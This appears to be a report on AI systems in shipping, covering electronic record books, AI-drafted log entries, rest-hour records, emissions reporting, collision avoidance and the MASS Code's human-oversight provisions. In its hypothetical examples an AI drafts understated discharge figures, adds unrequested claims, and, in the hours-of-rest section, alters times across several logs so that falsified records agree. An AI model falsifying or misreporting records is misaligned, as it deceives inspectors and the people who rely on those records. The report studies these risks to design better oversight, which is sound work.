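5. If anyone amends a verified entry, it returns to pending and the system notifies the master. The original and the amendment both stay visible, on the screen and in print.

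The last step follows an old rule for paper records. IMO's *Guidance for the Recording of Operations in the Oil Record Book* (2011) tells officers to strike out a wrong entry with a single line so that it stays legible, sign and date it, and write the correct entry after it. Software should also keep records that paper can't, logging any attempt to manipulate or falsify values that come in automatically and the time each person made, amended or verified an entry, so an inspector can see if somebody entered two weeks of operations in one afternoon.

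The officer consents before an entry is made, because a draft does not go into the book until she saves it. The master's step is closer to review after the fact, because a pending entry is already in the book and an inspector can read it.

The timing of that review depends on the record. For MARPOL books, IMO recommends that the master verify entries before arrival in port where possible. On a three-week ocean passage with six entries a day, a master who waited until the end would have 126 entries to verify, many about operations that nobody remembers well. The extra credential would prove that the master was there to approve them, but a master approving 126 entries in one sitting may stop reading them carefully, as people do with a long stream of permission requests.

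The ballast water rules are slightly stricter. Ships take on seawater as ballast for stability, and it can carry invasive species between ports. IMO's *Guidelines for the Use of Electronic Record Books under the BWM Convention* (2023) (resolution MEPC.372(80)) repeat most of the MARPOL text but specify verification weekly or before arrival in port, as appropriate. IMO's *Resolution MEPC.383(81)* (2024) then changed the ballast water convention itself. Since 1 October 2025, flag states must approve electronic ballast books, the officer in charge must sign each entry, and the master must verify groups of electronic entries "in a timely manner". According to INTERTANKO's *Ballast Water Record Book*, the book had already gained eight operation codes in February 2025, similar to those in the Oil Record Book.

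Some registers have stricter signature rules than IMO's guidelines. The Red Ensign Group, which covers the British shipping registers, requires an electronic signature that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. The Group's *MARPOL, Electronic Record Books* bars other users from amending or deleting an entry once an officer has signed it, whereas IMO's guidelines allow another user to amend it if the change is visible. If an engineer on a Red Ensign ship finds a mistake after the signer has gone on leave, they would presumably have to write a new entry that refers to the old one.

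Before a ship relies on an electronic record book, it needs a declaration from its flag state, or from a classification society acting for that state, that the system meets IMO's guidelines. Acceptance has widened. The United States at first opposed approving systems under those guidelines, but the UK P&I Club's *USCG to begin accepting ERBs* reports that Coast Guard inspectors examine electronic books much as they do written ones. In 2026, Japan approved a logbook from the software company NAPA for its fleet of more than 4,000 vessels, according to Digital Ship. ABS's *Electronic Record Books Under MARPOL and BWM Conventions* discloses that the classification society has approved a product from its own affiliate. A declaration covers how the system stores and protects entries, so an approved system can still contain wrong quantities.

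### Where a language model fits

IMO's guidelines encourage ships to install technology that enters required data automatically "to ensure accuracy". Kongsberg's *K-Fleet Logbook*, for example, collects data from ship systems so that the crew type less. Under the guidelines, the crew fall back on typing when equipment fails, and the system should record that the source has changed.

That works well for a ship's position, but the engineer who corrected 1.2 cubic metres to 0.9 was replacing the reading of a gauge that hadn't failed. A system built to protect automatic values might reject her correction, or log it as an attempt at falsification. It would be better to let her enter 0.9 as a manual measurement and keep the gauge's figure beside it, with her reason.

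Neither set of guidelines addresses a language model that drafts text. Original entries are protected only once a user saves them, so a draft that the engineer corrects before saving can disappear. The audit trail will show that she entered 0.9, but not that the software proposed 1.2. A company that wants to know how often its officers correct the software must store the drafts separately.

The guidelines also rely on personal logins to make each user accountable for false entries and omissions. A drafting program shouldn't be able to save an entry under its own account, or through an officer's open session while she is away. Using her session would also undermine the Red Ensign rule on sole control.

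When investigators ask for a certified printout, it should show the name and version of the electronic record book, but the guidelines don't mention the version of any separate model that drafted the text. Singapore's circular requires a new declaration after any change to the record book, including a version upgrade. A supplier that builds its language model into the approved product could therefore need a new declaration for every model update. If the supplier keeps the model outside the product, it could change the model weekly without telling anyone, which is more convenient but leaves the company to do the testing.

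The forms also change. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty Fourth Session* contains draft amendments that would add forced evaporation, in which heating coils boil off the water, to the listed ways of disposing of oily bilge water. A model trained on old record books might keep suggesting the old codes. IMO wants suppliers to finish updating approved systems before new rules take effect, and drafting tools need to be updated by the same deadline.

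### Sensor values, calculated values and generated statements

A single drafted entry can contain instrument readings, results the software calculated, and sentences a language model wrote. They look alike on the screen, but the signer needs different evidence for each.

A sensor value is a reading from an instrument, such as a GPS position or the level in a tank. The signer can compare it with a second instrument, check the time of the reading and find out when the sensor was last calibrated, since rereading the number won't show whether it is accurate.

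A calculated value is derived from other values by a fixed rule, as when software subtracts one tank level from another. The signer can redo the arithmetic, but errors there are rare, so she should check which readings were used, whether they cover the right period, and whether the units match.

A generated statement is text that a language model has composed about what happened or why. The Oil Record Book has several places for such statements. The officer must give the reason for any breakdown of the oil filtering equipment and describe the circumstances of any accidental spill, and there is also a code for general remarks. Electronic record books add more free text, because IMO recommends recording the reason for each amendment, and unverified entries should have a comment explaining why they have not been verified.

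A language model could fill all of these fields fluently. It might write "blocked filter" because blocked filters caused most of the failures in earlier records. The signer can't check this by redoing a calculation, so she needs a witness or a separate document, such as the work order for the repair. If she has neither, she should delete the sentence. IMO's model entry for a breakdown includes the reason "if known", so it is better to leave the reason blank than to enter a likely guess. An officer should give her reason for amending an entry in her own words, since the software has no access to what she was thinking.

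Machine translations of entries are also generated statements. Ballast entries must be in a working language of the ship, with a translation into English, French or Spanish if the working language isn't one of those. An officer who reads only one of the two versions can't verify the other. If the version she can't read is in the flag state's official language, it prevails in a dispute, so she could be bound by it.

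### A separator entry with one wrong figure

An oily-water separator removes oil from bilge water until the water contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million, and the ship can then discharge it overboard while under way. Suppose an invented ship runs its separator from 08:00 to 12:00. The water comes from a holding tank with a capacity of 20 cubic metres, and the crew sound the tank (measure its depth by hand) several times:

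| Time | Quantity in the tank |
|---|---|
| 20:00 the evening before | 12.6 m³ |
| 07:50 | 14.2 m³ |
| 12:10 | 8.6 m³ |

Overnight, 1.6 cubic metres of water ran in from the engine room and raised the tank's contents from 12.6 to 14.2 cubic metres. The ship then discharged 14.2 − 8.6 = 5.6 cubic metres. But the AI uses the evening sounding and calculates 12.6 − 8.6 = 4.0. It drafts an entry with the tank's name and capacity, the 4.0 cubic metres discharged, the 8.6 retained, the start and stop times, the ship's position at each, and the words "through 15 ppm equipment". Everything is right except the 4.0, which understates the discharge by 1.6 cubic metres.

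The system will save this entry because every field has a value. The entry will also pass a check on the separator's capacity. The separator is rated at 2 cubic metres an hour, so it could have handled up to 8 cubic metres in four hours, and both 4.0 and 5.6 are plausible. The log of attempted falsification will be empty because nobody has tampered with anything.

The engineer has to compare the draft with the sounding log and notice the times, because the starting level is now recorded only in that log. Sounding the tank again was the right check in the earlier example, but here it would mislead her. She would find 8.6 cubic metres, as in the draft, and might sign with more confidence, even though her measurement confirms only what is left in the tank.

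Comparing entries could work, depending on how the water arrived overnight. If an engineer started the pump by hand, the book should contain an entry for 1.6 cubic metres, with 14.2 retained. The software could subtract 4.0 from 14.2 and detect that the result, 10.2, conflicts with the 8.6 in the new draft. But if the pump started automatically, the form requires only the tank and the times when the crew switched the system between automatic and manual operation, not a quantity. IMO's guidance also makes it voluntary to record how much a bilge holding tank contains, so the official book may contain nothing that contradicts the 4.0.

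Commercial products offer checks of this kind. OneOcean's logbook shows visual alerts to the crew and to staff ashore when someone enters inaccurate data, according to Maritime Professional's *OneOcean Adds Electronic LogBooks to Its Platform*. To trigger such an alert, the software needs either another number to compare with the entry or a rule that the entry breaks.

The simplest rule to prevent this error would be to reject any starting level from a sounding taken more than an hour before the separator started. The software would then reject the 20:00 reading and look for the one from 07:50. The display could also show the subtraction with both times, as in "12.6 (20:00 yesterday) − 8.6 (12:10 today)". An engineer who knows that water runs in overnight would have a good chance of spotting the error from that, but much less chance if the screen showed only "4.0 m³" and a button.

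The master can easily check other parts of the entry. If the start and end positions are the same, for example, the ship may have been stationary when it discharged, which MARPOL doesn't allow. But to find the wrong quantity, he would have to open the sounding log. Suppose the engineer catches 60% of errors like this one, and the master catches 10% of those she misses. Together they catch 64%, only four percentage points more than the engineer catches alone.

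If the engineer notices the mistake that evening, she amends the entry to 5.6, and both figures remain visible. If the master has already verified the entry, the amendment returns it to pending. A port inspector might find the mistake by comparing the book with the sounding log, but by then the wrong figure is part of an official record, and false entries can lead to prosecution.

The AI might also add a remark that nobody requested and the form doesn't require, such as "Equipment operated normally throughout". The engineer could check it against the data stored in the separator's oil alarm, but she would do better to delete it, because she gains nothing by signing an extra claim.

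The officer should also check for missing entries. If the software overlooks a transfer, it produces no draft to review. A weekly comparison of pump running times with the entries in the record book would reveal the gap. IMO's guidance has a format for late entries that shows both the date of the operation and the date the officer recorded it. A drafting tool must use that format and never insert the missing operation into the sequence as though it had been recorded on time.

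### Hours of rest

Seafarers' rest records have a different weakness. The people who sign them usually know the truth, and may have reasons to sign something else.

Under the Maritime Labour Convention, the seafarer and either the master or someone the master authorises endorse the record, and the seafarer receives a copy. The usual minimum is 10 hours of rest in any 24-hour period and 77 hours in any seven days. The seafarer may split the 10 hours into no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long, and no more than 14 hours may pass between periods of rest.

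Because the rest requirement applies to "any 24-hour period", software that calculates compliance can't rely on totals for each calendar day. Suppose a seafarer rests from midnight to 10:00 on Monday, works until 14:00 on Tuesday, and then rests until midnight. Both calendar days contain 10 hours of rest, so the daily totals will show no problem, even though the seafarer has worked for 28 hours without a break. A program that moves a 24-hour window along the record will detect a full day with no rest.

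A rest record with correct arithmetic is still wrong if the hours entered are false. *A Culture of Adjustment*, the study of altered rest records mentioned earlier, traced much of the problem to crews that are too small for their busiest periods. An officer who has worked 16 hours in port may expect trouble from an inspector or the Company if she records them, and so may the master who assigned the work. The master's signature adds little to the officer's when both want the record to show fewer hours.

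AI could make rest records less accurate without anybody intending it. If a program drafts the record from the planned work schedule, the draft will nearly always comply with the rest limits, because the schedule was designed to comply. A seafarer who rested less than planned then has to correct the draft to make it true. A warning that turns red when rest falls below the limit has a similar problem, because it shows the crew who needs rest but also which number to change to hide the shortfall.

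Other records can expose a false one. If an engineer's rest record shows her asleep from 08:00 to 14:00, but other logs show her running the separator at 08:00 and sounding the tank at 12:10, at least one of the records is wrong. Electronic record books make this comparison easier because they keep the time and user for each action. However, if someone asks a language model with access to all the logs to make the week's records compliant, it might change times in several documents until they agree. Agreement between documents would then be much weaker evidence that any of them is true.

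A company can reduce the temptation to misreport hours by having seafarers enter their actual hours before they see the schedule or any warning. The software should then report shortfalls in rest to the master and the designated person ashore, and should never suggest different hours. This will only help if the company responds by reducing the work or adding crew. If it just asks those on board why their figures are bad, they will record better figures without getting more rest.

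### Emissions reports and their verifiers

Under the European Union's emissions monitoring regulation, a company calculates the greenhouse gases that each covered ship emits on voyages to, from and between European ports. An accredited verifier, independent of the company, assesses the monitoring plan and then the annual report. The company must submit the verified report by 31 March of the following year.

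Most of the report consists of calculated values. One permitted method takes the fuel in the tanks at the start of a period, adds deliveries, and subtracts the fuel left at the end and any pumped ashore. The company then multiplies the fuel used by a standard emission factor, which for heavy fuel oil is 3.114 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel.

Suppose a ship burns 10,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil in a year, all on voyages between EU ports, and so emits 31,140 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the AI that drafts the emissions report omits one delivery of 600 tonnes of fuel, the report will show 29,272 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is 1,868 too few. Shipping companies now have to buy allowances for these emissions, so at an illustrative price of €80 per tonne, the company would underpay by about €149,000.

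The verifier can consult evidence from outside the ship. The regulation requires comparing the reported emissions with an estimate based on tracking data and ship characteristics such as engine power. Wind and hull fouling make such estimates rough, so a gap of 6% might not stand out. The fuel supplier's delivery notes would show whether the reported figure is right, as long as the verifier sees all of them and not just the ones the software found.

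A report can still pass verification with small errors in it. EU rules generally treat an error as material when it reaches 5% of the reported total. The company must correct smaller errors that the verifier finds, but verifiers work largely from samples and won't find them all. If the AI labelled 500 tonnes of marine gas oil as heavy fuel oil, the report would be wrong by only about 46 tonnes of carbon dioxide and might well pass.

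The Motorship's *AI streamlines maritime emissions reporting* describes an Ulstein Digital product that gathers and validates data from onboard systems, compiles the emissions report and can send it directly to a verification platform with an audit trail. The company says this can cut reporting and verification time by up to 40%. Some of that saving must come from less typing and chasing of documents, which does no harm. But if the verifier works only from data that the same product has selected and validated, the verifier's check is much less independent. The verifier should also be able to get delivery notes from the supplier and some raw fuel readings.

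The verifier approves the annual report before the company submits it, but long after the crew recorded most of the fuel figures in it. If a fuel meter was faulty in January, the verifier may not ask about it until a year later, when the engineer who noticed something odd may be working on another ship.

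## AI advice and control in navigation and the engine room

An officer who doubts a suggested turn may have two minutes to decide, while a verifier can ask about a failed fuel meter months later. Many decisions on a ship fall between the two, and existing rules already name who makes the slower ones.

### Passage plans, routing changes and overhauls

A passage plan describes a ship's intended route from berth to berth, with the depths, tides, speeds and hazards along it. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, the master must make sure the ship has a plan before it sails. IMO's *Guidelines for Voyage Planning* (1999) divide the work into appraisal, planning, execution and monitoring. A junior officer usually drafts the plan, and the master approves its details before departure. The guidelines make no exception for routes drawn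 by software.

An AI draft changes what the approval has to cover. An officer who plots a route by hand has looked at every leg on the chart, and the master can ask her why she passed north of a bank. If software draws the route, the master may be the first person to look at it. The masters of *Ovit* and *Muros* failed to check even routes that a person had planned. It is safer if the junior officer checks the software's draft leg by leg, at a suitable chart scale, before the master sees it. For autonomous ships, IMO specifies in the MASS Code that a system able to develop a voyage plan should present it in a form that lets the master approve it.

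Weather routing is harder to classify, because advice about fuel can change the plan in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a ship must cross a shallow bar at a harbour entrance. The charted depth is 12.5 metres, and the tide will add 2.2 metres at the planned time. The ship draws 12.4 metres and sinks another 0.6 when moving through shallow water, so she clears the bottom by 1.7 metres, and the Company requires 1.2. Routing software then advises a slower speed that saves several tonnes of fuel and delays arrival by two hours. By then the tide adds only 1.1 metres, and the clearance falls to 0.6. An officer who accepted the advice as a small change of speed would have broken the plan the master approved.

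The master can deal with this by setting limits in advance. For example, the officer may accept any advice that keeps the ship within 5 miles of the planned track and brings it to the bar between 05:00 and 07:00, and must call the master about anything else. Similarly, under the MASS Code, an autonomous system should follow the route within predefined limits and alert the master if conditions call for going outside them.

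More routes will also arrive in a form that the ship's chart display can load. DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)* reports that the sub-committee has finished draft guidance on exchanging routes digitally. Typing in waypoints was slow and caused errors, but it made somebody look at each waypoint. An imported route should therefore appear beside the approved route as a proposal, with the changed legs marked, and the autopilot should keep following the approved route until the master accepts the new one.

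The master can reject a route for safety reasons whatever the software recommends. SOLAS regulation V/34-1 forbids anyone, including the owner, the charterer and the Company, from preventing or restricting the master from taking any decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. A Company rule that made the software's route compulsory in bad weather would conflict with this. A bonus for following 95% of the software's suggestions would put pressure on the master to accept its routes, even though it wouldn't openly forbid rejecting them.

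The master's discretion doesn't cover every preference about routes. In *The Hill Harmony*, which the House of Lords decided in 2000, a charterer had ordered a ship to take the shorter, northern route across the Pacific, as a routing service had advised. The master took a longer southern route because heavy weather had damaged the ship on an earlier northern voyage. The charterer won because the owners could not show a good enough safety reason for disobeying the order. A master who turns down an AI route should therefore record the forecast, the ship's condition and the reason at the time.

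In the engine room, the typical slow decision is when to overhaul a machine. The ISM Code makes the Company responsible for procedures to keep the ship maintained. The main classification societies' shared rules on planned maintenance put the chief engineer in charge of the scheme on board. If the machine counts towards the ship's classification survey, a longer interval between overhauls may also need the society's acceptance. South Korea has told IMO about AI maintenance tools meant to help seafarers, remote operators and inspectors make decisions, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

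Advice to bring an overhaul forward needs less scrutiny than advice to postpone one. If the software wrongly advises an early overhaul, the engineers open a healthy machine and see the mistake, though the work wastes money and careless reassembly can introduce a fault. If it wrongly advises postponing an overhaul from 12,000 running hours to 14,000, nobody opens the machine, and the first evidence of the mistake may be a breakdown. The chief engineer should approve each postponement on evidence that didn't come from the sensors the software relies on, such as an oil sample or a reading from a handheld vibration meter.

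### The lookout duty

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate", so that it can fully judge the situation and the risk of collision. An AI lookout system that works and suits the conditions is probably one of those means. An officer who switched it off in fog because its alerts were annoying would have trouble defending the decision after a collision.

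An AI system doesn't replace sight and hearing, at least on a ship with people on the bridge. Watchkeeping rules let the officer act as the only lookout in daylight under favourable conditions, but otherwise require a separate lookout with no duties that interfere with the job. The rules allow AI systems, but a company that uses one as a reason to do without the night lookout is removing someone the rules require.

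Rule 5 is also a reason not to make officers approve AI outputs during routine lookout work. An officer who has to confirm each vessel the camera identifies is reading a screen when she should be looking out of the window. In the head-on encounter described next, the ships would get about 150 metres closer during ten seconds of reading.

### Twelve minutes at six miles

Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. They will meet in 12 minutes if they are 6 miles apart, and in 2 minutes if they are 1 mile apart. The officer has less time than that to decide, because the turn has to start early enough to avoid a collision.

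If the other ship holds her course and both keep their speed, a turn of θ degrees at distance R makes the ships pass R × sin(θ/2) apart. This is because, as seen from the other ship, the turning ship then approaches along a line θ/2 degrees from the original one. The table shows the turn needed to pass 1 mile apart.

| Distance when the turn starts | Time until the ships would have met | Turn needed |
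|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 12 minutes | 19° |
| 4 miles | 8 minutes | 29° |
| 3 miles | 6 minutes | 39° |
| 2 miles | 4 minutes | 60° |
| 1.5 miles | 3 minutes | 84° |
| 1 mile | 2 minutes | No turn is enough |

In practice both ships should turn to starboard, and if each turns 30 degrees when they are 2 miles apart, they pass a mile apart. But an officer can't count on the other ship turning. Ships also take time to turn, so the table slightly overstates the passing distance after a late manoeuvre.

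Suppose the master wants 1 mile of clearance and no turn larger than 30 degrees. The turn must start by 3.9 miles, about 7 minutes and 45 seconds before the ships would meet. If an AI system proposes the turn at 6 miles, the officer has about 4 minutes and 15 seconds, or a little over three minutes after allowing one minute for the ship to respond. Prior consent works well here because she has time to look at the radar, find the other ship's lights, check that nothing is close on the starboard side, and say yes or no.

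If the system makes the same proposal at 4 miles, she has about 16 seconds to decide, which is less than the ship needs to respond. If she accepts a turn of up to 60 degrees, it can start as late as 2 miles, which again gives her about three minutes. The range at which she has too little time to consent therefore depends partly on how drastic a manoeuvre the master will allow, and the master should settle that before the watch begins.

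A system that asks for the officer's consent also needs a rule for what to do if the officer doesn't answer. If the officer is asleep or at the chart table, a system that waits for approval will keep the ship on its current course. Most ships have a bridge alarm that sounds if the officer doesn't respond to it for a set period, but IMO's performance standards allow that period to be up to 12 minutes. At that setting, two ships that were 6 miles apart when first detected could meet before the alarm sounded.

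One workable scheme sets its deadlines by the latest acceptable time to turn. If more than three minutes remain, the system proposes a turn and waits for the officer's consent. If she hasn't answered when one minute remains, it announces that it will turn unless she objects, and calls the master. If it first detects the danger with less than a minute left, it immediately carries out a manoeuvre from a set that the master has approved for those waters. The officer may still be looking for the other ship when the system stops waiting for her consent and starts relying on her to object, so the screen has to show which rule applies. She gets one minute to object because, as cited earlier, people need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified situations. A company would have to time its own officers before relying on either figure.

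The right fallback also depends on the ship. "Stop and wait for instructions" may suit a small harbour ferry very well, but it is of little use to a 300-metre ship with another ship 2 nautical miles ahead. IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop from full speed, which is about 2.4 nautical miles for a ship that size.

Slow targets give more time at a given distance, but a system may detect them later. On a ship making 15 knots, the officer has 12 minutes before reaching a stationary fishing boat 3 miles ahead. If the boat is wooden and unlit, and the camera first detects it at three-quarters of a mile, she has three minutes. A system's average detection range is therefore a poor basis for an approval rule. The company needs to know the range for the vessels the system detects latest, at night and in rain.

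### When machinery has to act

Ship safety rules dealt with human control over automation long before AI. On ships built since July 2004, SOLAS requires automation that slows or stops the main propulsion to warn the officer of the watch in time to assess the situation, and to let the officer intervene. The officer therefore has a veto, in the terms used here, except when intervening would quickly destroy the machinery, such as when an engine is running too fast.

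The warning goes to the bridge because a shutdown that saves the engine can endanger the ship. In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off the Norwegian coast and, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority, came within about a ship's length of running aground with more than 1,300 people on board. The running generators had too little lubricating oil in their tanks, which combined with the ship's motion in the rough sea to cause the blackout. The useful time for a human decision was before the blackout, when somebody could still have topped up the oil or kept the ship in port. Faster approval during the blackout would not have helped much, so an AI system that monitors oil levels should prompt the decision earlier.

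An AI engine controller can make many small adjustments within limits that the chief engineer has set, since waiting for consent to each one would defeat its purpose. But starting even a cheap cooling pump, which software can stop seconds later, could injure an engineer who has his hands inside. Under the MASS Code, there should be measures to prevent machinery from starting autonomously or remotely while people on board are operating or servicing it. A physical lock and an isolated power supply do this better than an on-screen approval prompt, because the person approving the start from the control room may not know where everyone is.

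### What the MASS Code says about control

Kei (2026) wrote in *MASS Momentum* in August that attention had moved from fully unmanned ships towards supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation. Kei is a vice president of the classification society ABS, which has a commercial interest in approving such ships, but the text of the MASS Code supports the description. IMO included human oversight in the Code's stated aims and required every ship to have a human master. An operator may control some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre away from the ship, and may override the system by taking back control of a function.

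| Provision | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| II/8.7.1 | People managing the ship's operation can understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override if required | Which decisions they verify, and whether they do so before the system acts |
| II/8.7.4 | They have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control | How many seconds or minutes are ample |
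| II/10.7 | The software lets them verify its behaviour at any time, and take over quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption | How a designer should test this |
| II/9.10 | Logs allow a complete reconstruction of operations, including automated decisions, and last at least 30 days | Whether to keep them longer |
| III/16.5 | The override is simple, independent of the system it controls, and allows control immediately | Whether the person using it is ready |
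| II/14.2.1 | One master is responsible for a ship at any time, and must be aboard if anyone else is | How many ships one master may have |

The phrase "as appropriate" means that the Code does not require a person to verify every decision before the system acts on it. The Code specifies the master's approval for the voyage plan but has no such step for collision avoidance. This fits the time available in the head-on meeting, where a person can easily give approval hours ahead but cannot do so in the last minute.

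The Code's "ample time" requirement is hard to meet because the people responsible must also always be able and prepared to take over from an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". No one who has just looked up to find an oncoming ship a mile away could do that. A designer who follows the text must therefore either have the operator follow the encounter from the start or have the system finish the manoeuvre itself and hand over afterwards. The operator still needs an immediate override in case the system is plainly turning the wrong way, but using it halfway through a sound turn may cause a collision.

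The Code sets out two stages for when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. If one function goes outside its limits but the ship as a whole can still operate safely, the ship is in a degraded state and continues operating. If the ship as a whole can't stay within its limits, it should enter a fallback state defined and tested beforehand, and notify the people responsible. There may be several fallback states, and designers have to show that each one keeps the situation from getting worse.

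The 30-day minimum for keeping logs is short for studying approvals. On a five-week voyage, the system could erase records from the first days before the ship arrives. A company that wants to know how often its officers rejected proposals, and how long they took to decide, should keep the records for a year or more, including those of proposals that nobody accepted.

The Code does not cover most ships with AI on the bridge. It is non-mandatory, and its preamble says that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS". To qualify, a ship must use autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform. The Code also applies only to cargo ships, and only where the flag state considers that following the existing rules would be impracticable or insufficient. A crewed container ship with a lookout aid remains subject to SOLAS and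 the collision regulations.

The boundary is somewhat unclear. The Code applies to individual functions even when a crew handles everything else, so a crewed ship whose software avoids other vessels by itself could come under it for that function. The Code's definition of a control action includes acquiring and analysing information as well as deciding and acting, similar to the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues. On a literal reading, a camera system that analyses traffic by itself already performs a control action. For some years, the flag state's judgement will probably matter more than the definitions.

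IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session in May 2026 but left several questions for later. It had no time to design the "experience-building phase", in which governments will report how the Code works in practice. It postponed a Saudi proposal on how people and automation interact until that phase, and saw no need yet for separate provisions on how a master may delegate tasks. One delegation doubted that anyone had enough experience of remote operations centres to treat them as an extension of the bridge, but the final text lets flag states treat them that way.

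The committee's next session, MSC 112, is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so no decisions from it existed as of 5 December. Its planned work includes the framework and reporting form for the experience-building phase, and the route-exchange guidance is due for approval. According to IMO (2026), a mandatory code should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

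### Trials of AI lookout and avoidance

Published trials show that these systems can handle a great deal of ordinary traffic. In early 2022 the small Japanese container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay in about 40 hours. Orca AI, which supplied the lookout software, reported that the ship sailed autonomously for 99% of the time and made 107 collision-avoidance manoeuvres without human intervention. The same year, Avikus reported that the gas carrier *Prism Courage* had covered about half of a 20,000-kilometre voyage from the United States to South Korea under the company's system. Avikus said the system had recognised nearby ships about 100 times to avoid collisions and improved fuel efficiency by about 7%.

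Both companies sell the product, and their results are counts of successes. The results don't show how many vessels the system detected late, how many turns an experienced officer would have made differently, or how often the crew would have stepped in if they had not been encouraged to leave the system alone during the trial.

By the rule of three, even if all 107 of *Suzaku*'s manoeuvres were sound and each was independent evidence, the true rate of bad manoeuvres could still be as high as about 2.8%, or three on the next voyage of the same kind. Many of the manoeuvres took place in the same waters and weather, so they are not fully independent and the real limit is higher. The second stage of the Japanese programme behind *Suzaku* uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, which should add more variety.

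A Danish project compared navigators with software more fairly than a count of successful manoeuvres does, because it tested both on the same scene at the same time. In *Outlook for navigation* (2018), Blanke and colleagues had navigators wear eye-tracking glasses on ships in coastal waters while cameras and object-recognition software monitored the surroundings, so they could compare when the navigator's gaze settled on an object with when the software detected it. Gaze is an imperfect measure of what a navigator notices, since she can look straight at a buoy without registering it, as the accident reports show, or notice a ship from the corner of her eye.

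To set an approval rule, a shipping company would also need such a trial to report the distance at which the system first detected each vessel, sorted by vessel size and visibility, and the number of false alerts per watch. If a system gives six alerts in each four-hour watch and a ship meets real danger once in 30 watches, the officer will dismiss about 180 alerts for each one that matters, and could get into the habit of dismissing them too quickly.

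### One operator and several ships

Remote operation saves little labour if each ship needs its own operator ashore, so designers hope that one person can supervise several. MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015, planned for one operator to monitor six unmanned ships on the open ocean.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 32 participants in a simulated control centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The researchers varied several conditions, including whether participants supervised one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and had decision-support software. Performance depended partly on the time available. The participants knew that something would happen and that no lives were at risk, whereas a real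 operator might watch three ships for a month without an event. The results are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for deciding how many ships a person can safely supervise for a year.

The more ships an operator handles, the more often two need attention at once. Suppose each ship calls for ten minutes of the operator's attention once every five hours on average, at random times. While the operator is dealing with one ship, the chance that another calls is about 6% with three ships in total and 15% with six. These clashes happen about once every two 12-hour watches with three ships and about twice per watch with six. Doubling the number of ships makes clashes about five times as common because there are more calls and each is more likely to coincide with another.

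Real calls are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Fog, a busy strait or a bad software update can affect several ships at once. If the first ship needs the operator for ten minutes and the second must turn within four, someone else has to take over the second ship or it has to act alone. The MASS Code partly addresses this. A display that shows alerts for several ships should let the operator pass those for selected ships to another workstation, and abnormal conditions affecting more than one ship should count as alarms. A flag state may also have to review its approval of a remote operations centre if the company adds a second ship. Whether a second operator is on duty, including at night, still depends on the centre's staffing plan.

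Prior consent works badly when one operator oversees several ships. If an operator must approve every manoeuvre for six ships, approval will be the slowest step in each manoeuvre. The company can give each operator fewer ships in coastal waters, or let the ships manoeuvre within approved limits and bring in the operator early when something looks unusual. If it chooses the second option, it should count how often two ships need the same operator at the same time, because that number will rise before an accident happens.

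### The European proposal and marine equipment

Nothing at IMO, including the MASS Code, sets technical standards for the AI inside a radar or chart display on an ordinary ship. The European Commission's proposal on safety-related AI is meant to fill this gap. It covers equipment that SOLAS already requires, where software might classify radar targets, use an electronic chart to warn of grounding, or rank distress alerts. The standards would deal with risk management, data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity, human oversight and the ability to reconstruct events.

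The proposal names two opposite dangers on the bridge, automation bias and distrust of valid warnings. It would address both through type approval, in which an authority tests a model of equipment before manufacturers can sell it for use on ships. The proposal presents this as an advantage, since manufacturers would have to prove compliance and crews would get no extra paperwork. Type approval also limits what the standards could do, because a laboratory test can show that a display gives the officer the information she needs to reject a warning, but not that she has time to do so or that her company hasn't given her other duties.

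The plan was to write the standards in 2027 and 2028. At the May session, IMO's committee discussed a paper from Austria and other countries in favour of them. Some delegations thought it too early to start the work at the next meeting, and others wanted a wider scope that included AI in shore-based companies. The committee noted the paper and invited a fuller proposal for a non-mandatory instrument at a future session. There is no international AI standard today, so a company buying an AI lookout system can't ask for a certificate against one.

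EU law also covers the same equipment, but indirectly. Directive 2014/90/EU governs marine equipment on ships that fly EU flags, and the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers some of the AI in that equipment. According to the Commission, however, Article 105 of the Act works through the directive. When the Commission adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include human oversight. The manufacturer of an AI-equipped radar would therefore find its detailed duties in the marine equipment rules, though most of those duties have yet to appear there. An AI tool that ranks job applicants in the same company's office is not marine equipment, so this arrangement doesn't apply to it.

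### Consent or a system that acts

The argument for letting a proven system act begins with how people perform now. An IMO analysis of 70 casualty investigations, summarised by Bureau Veritas, traced collisions to poor lookout and poor teamwork on the bridge. A system that turns the ship when the officer has fallen asleep would prevent some of these collisions. Like other accident evidence, the analysis can't show how often an officer's lookout works, or how often software would have made things worse. But it undermines the idea that asking for an officer's consent always adds a careful check.

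The ITF, an international federation of transport workers' unions, warns that automated management systems can make decisions without human oversight, and that seafarers may have little ability to challenge them. It also says its research shows that safety margins narrow when companies exclude workers' expertise. The federation represents people whose jobs are at stake, and its warning is more about management systems than collision avoidance. But its point about expertise also applies on the bridge, because an officer who never decides when to turn will be less able to judge whether the machine is turning too late.

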